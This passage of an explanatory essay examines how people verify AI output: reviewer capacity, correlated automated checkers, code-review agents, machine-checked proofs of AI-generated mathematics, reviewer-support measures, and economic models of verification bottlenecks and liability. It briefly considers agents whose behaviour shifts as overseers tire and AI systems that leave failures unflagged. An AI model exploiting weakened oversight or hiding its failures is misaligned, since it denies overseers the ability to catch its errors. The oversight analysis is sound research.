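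Some actions are reversible for the organisation but not for the people affected. The benefits agency could pay refused applicants provisionally for two weeks while they pointed out mistakes. The woman with the back pay would then have money for rent, and a reviewer could use her explanation to find the right line of the payslip. But the agency would have to reclaim the money from everyone it had refused correctly, and many of them would already have spent it. Those debts would cause hardship too, and the agency should take that into account before it calls the design safe.

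### Limiting output to what reviewers can absorb

An organisation can also limit its output to what its reviewers can examine. Naito argued in August 2026 that better accuracy can't replace such a limit. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, so the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals (3 × ½ = 1.5). At the benefits agency, 10,000 claims with a 2% error rate contain 200 errors, and 30,000 claims with a 1% error rate contain 300. The same five reviewers would also read only 1% of the claims instead of 3%, so the errors that reach the public would rise by slightly more than half, from about 196 to 298.

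Whether the public is worse off depends on what would have happened to the other 20,000 claims without automation. If staff would have decided them by hand with a 3% error rate, they would have made 600 more errors, for a total of 800, so automation prevents 500 errors a day. Naito's argument is stronger for output that exists only because AI made it cheap to produce, such as speculative patent applications. Naito also limits the argument to fields where failures do severe harm. In those fields, society may care more about the number of failures than the rate.

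The argument for limiting how much each person may submit is that it slows the growth of work awaiting review. If that work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. In 2026 the research repository arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

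Simple limits are easy to get around. When the European Patent Office began to charge more for applications with many claims, which define what a patent protects, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. Naito therefore proposes a score that combines several countable features, such as the numbers of claims, pages and references, and a fixed weekly budget of review time. A submission that scored above a threshold could still enter the queue if the submitter waited in person. In one example, a submission at eight times the threshold would require a sixteen-hour wait. Naito chose time over money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others.

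These rules keep reviewers from rushing, but they shift the burden to applicants. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled, live far away or can't take time off, and Naito proposes waivers for them. A fixed budget also doesn't keep the queue short. If submissions grow by 30% a year, the share that reviewers can accept halves every 2.6 years. In Naito's simulation, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but the inputs were assumptions and no institution has tried the full design. The design would suit journals and software projects better than a benefits agency, which can't tell people in need to apply less often.

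### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Automated checkers save reviewers' reading time, and adding another costs little. Suppose a checker catches 70% of the agency's 200 errors and staff correct everything it catches, which leaves 60. If a second checker also catches 70% and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it catches 42 of those 60 and leaves 18. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 60 remain.

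Most pairs would fall somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), then:

errors left = 200 × (0.09 + 0.21*ρ*)

| Second checker | Correlation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| Independent | 0 | 18 |
| Some shared blind spots | 0.5 | 39 |
| Same blind spots | 1 | 60 |

A weaker checker can therefore be more useful than a copy of a good one. Adding an independent checker that catches only 40% of errors would leave 36 errors, while adding any number of copies of the first checker would leave 60. The agency can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by running both on known errors. Two independent checkers that each miss 15 of 50 known errors would have four or five misses in common on average, while two with the same blind spots would have all 15 in common.

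False alarms limit the gain from a second checker if people have to confirm what the checkers flag. Suppose each checker wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 correct claims. One checker produces 238 flags a day, which the agency's five reviewers can handle. Two independent checkers produce about 377, but the reviewers have time for only 300. If the reviewers took the flags in random order, they would see about 145 errors, only five more than with one checker. If they started with the claims that both checkers had flagged, they would see about 159.

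Naito objects that if one AI system checks another, somebody has to check the checker, and that this chain ends with a person who has limited time. The objection is strongest where the law holds someone responsible for every decision. It is weaker when the goal is to measure reliability, because reviewers can estimate the checker's failure rate from a sample of its work.

### Code-review agents on real pull requests

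Code-review agents are AI tools that comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests on GitHub in projects with AI-generated code. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only agents had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging them, and 21.6% of the second.

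These figures don't show that the agents reviewed badly. People choose what to read, and a change that interests nobody may receive only automatic comments and never be merged. A lower merge rate could also be a good sign if the agents had found real faults. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that the association does not establish a cause.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the comments on the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that developers had abandoned. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantive problem such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. They conclude that unhelpful comments contribute to abandonment, but they didn't examine the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been just as unhelpful. A larger analysis they cite provides more direct evidence of wasted attention. In it, developers acted on 60% of comments from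 people but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from agents.

Review agents often check code written by coding agents from the same provider, so the two could share blind spots, although the study didn't measure this. The study recommends giving review agents narrow jobs, such as looking for security faults. This fits Anthropic's test, where a classifier built to block dangerous commands stopped far more of them than people did.

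### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable automated checkers. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer then tests every step against fixed rules of logic. When an AI system writes the proof, Lean can catch errors the system misses, because it rejects any step that breaks the rules, however convincing the step looks.

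Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer proves that the agency's software never refuses anyone whose monthly income is below the limit. If the formal statement defines monthly income as the total on the latest payslip, the proof is valid but the software still refuses the woman.

Reading a statement and its definitions can take far less time than reading a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's agents translated the theorem's proof into about 13 million lines of formal code in 11 days, and that experts accepted the result. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while formalising another famous proof. In May, however, Meta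 claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, and the work turned out to be full of errors.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of which an unreleased model had produced. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to check all 722.

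*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of it had complete formal proofs in Lean, while Quanta Magazine later put the share at about a third. The paper added that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Outside mathematicians have checked only a small part of the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos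 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a formal proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and two more depended on it. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding them.

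In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published a written paper and a machine-checked proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the two don't match. An estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the written paper is stronger than what the Lean code proves, so the code can't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study with this finding, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

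The mismatch matters more to readers who want to learn the method and use it elsewhere, because they need a correct paper. Readers who only want to know whether the result is true can rely on the Lean proof once experts agree that its statement is the right one.

OpenAI has since arranged some expert review in advance. In October it claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will check the proof, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. They asked OpenAI to publish the text and the Lean version at once so that others could check them too. For a result in quantum physics, OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. Withholding a proof keeps other researchers from spending time on it if it is faulty,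 but also keeps them from helping to find any errors.

### Supporting the reviewers who remain

All four designs leave some decisions to people. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to help those people stay alert and skilled, grouped into friction at the moment of decision, better choice of what needs approval, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling and role design. They describe two of the proposals below as new and draw the rest from earlier work. They don't test any of the proposals and call for others to do so.

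| Proposal | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Restore attention | A half-hour break restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, on a much simpler task |
| Planted errors, or "canaries" | Reveal lapses in attention | Mixed results when tested as a way to improve visual search |
| Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's | Prevent anchoring, the pull of an answer seen first | Earlier research on similar prompts, with signs that users dislike them |
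| Rotation between work with and without AI | Prevent fatigue and over-reliance | A 1996 experiment on moving tasks between people and automation |
| Regular practice without AI | Preserve expertise | Bainbridge proposed it in 1983; the evidence on lost skills is indirect |
| Keeping the overseer separate from anyone who benefits from approval | Protect motive | Argument only |
| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | Detect nominal review | New and untested |
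| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | Detect weakening oversight | New and untested |

Even the tested proposals need new trials, because a remedy that works for people watching a clock face may not work for people supervising a coding agent. Breaks, rotation and planted errors are the best candidates to try first. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, they don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time, so they can still help when that judgment has deteriorated. Monitoring reviewers is riskier because it is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance.

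Separating roles would change how people use coding agents more than any other proposal on the list. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who wants the task finished. A company could instead ask a colleague to approve the few irreversible actions, but the colleague would need time to understand the task.

Most of these measures take review time. If reviewers spend nine minutes on a claim instead of six because they record their own decision first, the agency's team can review 200 claims a day instead of 300. To catch as many errors as before, the team would have to raise its catch rate by half, for example from 50% to 75%. The slower pace is easier to manage if the agency has already reduced the number of claims that need human review.

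## Whether human checking limits the gains from AI

If the agency's system doubled its output, the five reviewers would still read 300 claims a day, and all the extra claims would go out unread. Catalini and colleagues argue that the same shortage of human checking will limit what whole economies gain from AI. They assume that automation keeps getting cheaper and that human verification, the work of establishing whether an output is right, doesn't keep pace. They also assume that unverified output is worth little or does harm, and that firms use it anyway because other people bear part of that harm.

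An older line of economics suggests the opposite. It describes firms in which experts deal only with the problems others can't solve, so a few experts can support a great deal of work. The disagreement is largely about what happens when a machine fails.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm automates a task if the machine costs less than *w*, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The firm can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than *B*, the most it will pay for assurance. The two conditions are:

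automate if: difficulty of the task ÷ computing power < *w*

verify if: *w* × time until the truth is known ÷ experience < *B*

It can take milliseconds to learn that a program fails to compile and years to learn whether an investment in a start-up paid off. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because whoever vouches for the result stays responsible until the outcome is known. Experience shortens the wait because experts can often predict the outcome.

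Suppose a novice paid $30 an hour needs ten hours to verify a report, so the check costs $300. Someone with five times the experience needs two hours. At $40 an hour, her check costs $80 and fits a budget of $100. At $200 an hour, it costs $400 and the firm can't afford her. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease", in which experts' wages rise faster than the time they save. By the same formula, though, the novice would now be the cheaper verifier. The disease is therefore a threat only where novices can't do the check at all, which is plausible for difficult work, but the formula doesn't account for it.

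The share of tasks that machines can do at an acceptable cost is *m*_A, and the share that people can affordably verify is *m*_H. The verifiable share, *s*_v, counts the tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the difference between the first two:

measurability gap = *m*_A − *m*_H

More computing power raises *m*_A towards 100%. Only more experience, faster feedback, lower wages or a larger budget can raise *m*_H, and automation reduces experience by removing the work that trains junior staff. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the gap between the two to widen.

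### A gap of zero with nothing verified

If machines can do half of all tasks and people can verify only the other half, the gap between the two shares is zero, even though people cannot verify any of the machines' work.

| Machines can do | People can verify | Both | Measurability gap | Machines can do but nobody can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | the same 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | the other 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
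| 20% | the other 80% | 0 | −60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50%, all within the 90% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The subtraction compares the sizes of two groups of tasks and ignores how far they overlap. The last column, *m*_A − *s*_v, is the one that matters. Catalini and colleagues say so themselves and accept that the gap can be negative. Yet they put the gap, not the last column, into their equation for alignment, which is the degree from 0 to 1 to which AI systems follow human intent. In the long run it settles at:

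alignment = oversight ÷ (oversight + *η* × gap)

Oversight is the share of human time that goes into steering and verifying machines, *η* is how readily the systems drift from what people want, and a negative gap counts as zero. In the second row of the table, alignment settles at 1 as long as there is any oversight. The model measures harm as (1 − alignment) × unverified share × machine work, so in this case it predicts no harm even though no one can check any machine output. If we replace the gap with the 50% in the last column, and set oversight at 0.1 and *η* at 1 for illustration, alignment settles at about 0.17.

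The same flaw could mislead a government that used the gap as a target. Teaching people to verify more of the tasks that machines can't do would narrow the gap without reducing the risk. Catalini and colleagues defend the measure for cases in which automation expands faster than affordable verification. The measure does work once machines can do nearly everything, because machines can then do every task that people can verify. Until then, measuring the risk requires knowing which tasks machines can do and people can also verify.

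### How strong the premises are

Few people dispute that automation is getting cheaper. Catalini and colleagues partly build in the premise that verification can't keep up, because in their formulas computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of checking it. When they let AI check AI, the measured cost of verification falls, but they assume the checker shares so many of the other system's blind spots that drift speeds up many times over. They don't estimate how much faster it gets. They also accept that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to find.

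Whether faster checks help enough depends on how fast output grows. If the agency's software showed reviewers the relevant line of the payslip, a review might take three minutes instead of six, and coverage would rise from 3% of claims to 6%. Coverage would fall back to 3% once the number of claims doubled. At the software company that set out to double its output, pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers, so each review would have had to take half as long to keep up.

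Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification strictly caps the value an economy can get from AI. Their production equation doesn't support this, because it counts useful machine work as *s*_v × machine work, where *s*_v is a share of tasks, not a number of hours. If people can verify 40% of tasks and machine work grows a hundredfold, verified machine work also grows a hundredfold without any more verifiers. The equation then combines this work with human steering. If the two have equal weight and steering stays fixed, the combined input grows roughly tenfold. Scarce human time therefore slows the gains in the formal model but doesn't stop them. The equation has no limit like the agency's 1,800 minutes a day, although Catalini and colleagues describe one in words when they say that deployment beyond what verifiers can handle lowers the verified share.

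The third premise is the weakest as a general claim. The production equation gives unverified work no value even when it is correct, but the agency's system decides 98% of its claims correctly whether or not anyone reads the decisions. Suppose each wrong decision costs a claimant $2,400, and deciding a claim by hand takes 12 minutes, or $6 in wages. If staff get 3% of claims wrong, a decision by hand costs $78 on average, including the harm from errors. An unread machine decision costs $48 on average, ignoring the price of the software, which is $30 less. If staff get only 1% wrong, a decision by hand costs $30, which is $18 less than the machine's. The value of an unverified decision therefore depends on the machine's error rate, which random checks can estimate, and on the alternative.

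The premise is more convincing for rare disasters, which a sample of ordinary size won't contain, and for work whose faults take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues compare unverified output to debt, because it passes every available test until a hidden fault causes damage. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini cites as a precedent the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. The crash shows that such failures happen, but not whether their total harm would exceed the value of everything that unverified systems get right.

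The fourth premise, that outsiders bear part of the harm, clearly holds for some decisions. The woman with the back pay, for example, loses her housing support, while the agency loses almost nothing. But the premise doesn't hold for every example in the paper. Zillow, an American property company, bought homes at prices set by a model that overvalued them, and bore much of the resulting loss itself. A firm that expects such losses has its own reasons to pay for verification.

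### Experts who see only the exceptions

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) asked how a firm should organise knowledge when it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. His answer was a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and specialists deal with the rest.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. A worker with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up, and takes the others to an expert. Each question uses up *h* of the expert's time, whether or not she knows the answer. Since a worker asks about a share 1 − *z* of problems, one expert can serve:

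number of workers = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

If answering a question takes an expert a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem (*h* = 0.1) and workers solve 90% of problems themselves, one expert can serve 100 workers. If the expert can solve 99% of problems, her team solves 99 problems in the time she would need to attempt one alone.

AI agents can fill the workers' places. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more agents than experts can help. The rest work without human help, solve what they can, and produce nothing when they fail. In their model, AI raises total output and total labour income, though some people earn less. Human expertise is scarce here too, but people can still use unsupervised agents.

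Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise people and can't carry out work itself, perhaps because of regulation. The least knowledgeable workers earn more than they would with autonomous AI, because machines don't compete with them for routine work. Total output is lower, since some computing power goes unused. The model leaves out any harm from failed tasks, so it can't show whether any gain in safety would justify the lost output.

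The market outcome in this model is also efficient, so the externality that worries Catalini and colleagues does not arise. That result depends on the assumptions that everyone knows how capable each person and machine is, and that one firm's choices affect others only through prices. Both assumptions may fail when an error that no one reviewed harms a claimant who never chose the system.

### Failures that nobody flags

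A worker in Garicano's model knows when she is stuck, but the agency's system doesn't detect when it is. If failures aren't flagged and the expert has to spend time *h* on every output, she can serve only 1 ÷ *h* agents, or 10 instead of 100.

The difference grows as the AI improves. The table keeps *h* at 0.1 and adds a case in which the expert gives every output a quick check, then deals with each failure in full. The quick check takes 0.01 and reliably finds the failures.

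| What the expert has to read | Agents served if AI solves 90% | Agents served if AI solves 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Only failures, all of which the AI flags | 100 | 1,000 |
| Every output in full | 10 | 10 |
| Every output quickly, then the failures in full | 50 | 91 |

When the AI flags its failures, cutting them by nine-tenths lets the expert support ten times as many agents. When it doesn't, and she reads everything in full, better AI doesn't increase the number she can support. In the last row, she could never support more than 100 agents, however good the AI became, because the quick checks alone would fill her time. Halving the time for a quick check would double that limit. This is the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe, and it appears in Garicano's model once the AI no longer flags its failures.

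Most real systems flag only some of their failures. Suppose an AI that solves 90% of problems flags 80% of its failures and none of its correct outputs. The expert then sees eight outputs in every 100 and can serve 125 agents, more than with perfect flags, but two wrong outputs in every 100 go out unread. A manager who judged systems by how many agents each expert supports would prefer this system to one that flags every failure. If the AI also flagged a tenth of its correct outputs, the expert would see 17 outputs in every 100 and could serve 59 agents.

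The agency's risk score is an incomplete flag of this kind. With it, each reviewer can be responsible for 2,000 claims a day instead of 60, but 80 errors a day go out unread. In the fact-checking analysis based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the statements on which the model was unsure contained at most about half of its errors. When a program fails its tests, by contrast, the failure is flagged with almost no effort. The answer to the dispute therefore varies by kind of work, depending on what share of failures the system flags.

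It also depends on how much harm a failure does. If ten agents each solve 90% of problems and give no sign when they fail, an expert who can solve 99% adds 0.9 of a solved problem on average by checking all ten. Working alone, she would solve 0.99, so if failures do no harm, she should do her own work. But if each wrong output does some damage and she can stop all of them, including those she can't correct, checking becomes the better use of her time once the damage exceeds 9% of the value of a correct output. Ide and Talamàs assume that failures do no harm, and even slight harm is enough to reverse the advice.

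Their model also ranks people and AI on one scale of knowledge, so an expert who knows more than the AI can solve everything it can. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), the AI has more of one kind of knowledge and people have more of another. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone, a benefit of hierarchies that the single-scale model leaves out. But an expert who knows less than the AI about part of the work may also miss its mistakes there, in which case she could not reliably answer the questions that reach her.

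### Paying for failures instead of preventing them

If firms skip checks because others bear the harm, the obvious remedy is to make the firms pay for it. The more accurate the system, the larger the share of the harm they must bear before they will check. The $3 review described earlier catches 80% of errors, which cost claimants $2,400 each. At an error rate of 2%, it prevents $38.40 of harm on average, so a firm will pay for it if the firm bears at least 8% of the harm. At an error rate of 0.2%, the review prevents only $3.84 of harm. That is still more than the review costs, but the firm will pay for it only if it bears at least 78% of the harm.

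Liability rarely makes a firm bear all the harm it causes. If only one wronged claimant in five finds out and complains, a firm that compensates every complaint in full bears only 20% of the harm. A firm with $1 million in assets bears at most 2% of a $50 million disaster. Liability also can't make an uncheckable output checkable, but it can make the firm charge more for the work or refuse it, which may be the right result.

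Insurance can replace some checking. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when an agent fails, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". An insurer can set the premium from the error rate and the average loss, without reading every claim. With a 2% error rate and an average loss of $2,400, the premium would be $48 a claim before the insurer's own costs. Reviewers could then check a random sample, to set the premium, and the claims that people dispute. Buyers could also learn something about quality from the price of the guarantee, because an insurer that had measured the failures would charge more to cover a worse system.

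An insured firm has less reason to be careful, so the insurer would have to inspect its work or make it bear part of each loss. Faults shared by many firms are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, losses exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the firms all use the same model and always fail together, the insurer loses $1 billion about once a century. The expected cost is the same, but $20 million in reserves would cover only 2% of that loss. Catalini and colleagues predict that a few companies with large balance sheets will come to dominate this business. They base this on reasoning about liability, not on data from insurance contracts.

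Reputation costs less than either remedy, but it works only if customers discover faults and can go elsewhere. Suppose a seller saves $2 a month per customer by skipping checks, and loses the customer when a fault comes to light. The seller has saved only $2 if that happens after a month, but $48 if it happens after two years, when the customer may no longer remember who supplied the work. Buyers won't pay extra for checked work if they can't tell it from unchecked work, so careful sellers lose business to careless ones. Reputation doesn't protect benefits claimants, who have no other agency to go to, and compensation ordered by a court or paid by an insurer can't undo an eviction.

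### Data that would separate the theories

Wages are a poor test between the two theories because both predict that experts will do well. The most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI in the main case that Ide and Talamàs model. Catalini and colleagues expect high pay for people who can verify AI output and take responsibility for it. Ide and Talamàs cite research which found that, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, American job advertisements fell for office roles that need little knowledge and rose for those that need a lot. Either theory could explain this, and so could an economic slowdown that hit junior hiring first.

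How experts spend their time would tell us more. If they mostly answer questions that AI systems pass to them, and the number of outputs per expert grows as error rates fall, Garicano's account fits. If they spend their days reading ordinary output, and that number stays flat as the systems improve, verification is the bottleneck. The number would also rise if experts simply stopped reading, so researchers would need random checks of the unread output to rule that out. Garicano and Hubbard's *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* tested a model of hierarchies on confidential records of thousands of law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. A similar survey today could ask each office how many AI outputs it produces, how many a person reads, and who reads them.

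Prices could test Catalini and colleagues' assumption that unverified output has little or negative value. They predict that buyers will pay more for work with a trustworthy record of how someone produced and approved it. A seller could offer the same AI service with and without a guarantee to randomly chosen customers and see how much more they pay for the guarantee. Insurance premiums would be better evidence, provided the policies cover harm to outsiders. If insurers who had studied the losses charged 1% of the price of unchecked work to cover its failures, the assumption would be wrong for that trade. If they charged more than the work sells for, or refused to cover it at any price, the assumption would look much stronger.

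Output figures need to include the cost of failure. Firms may produce more code, reports and decisions while the cost of repairs, refunds and compensation grows faster, and a count of finished work would not show that cost. If the theory is right, hidden faults should surface soon in work with quick feedback and years later in work with slow feedback. A researcher could test this by following both kinds of work from the date each firm adopted AI and comparing firms that kept checking with firms that stopped.

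A change in liability law would test the externality directly. If one state made firms liable for AI errors and its neighbour didn't, Catalini and colleagues would expect firms in the first state to check more, to withdraw AI from work they couldn't check, and to cause less harm. If firms checked more and harm stayed the same, then either the unchecked output was already about as good as the checked output, or the extra checks were done in name only. Planting errors in the output and counting how many the reviewers caught would help distinguish these explanations.
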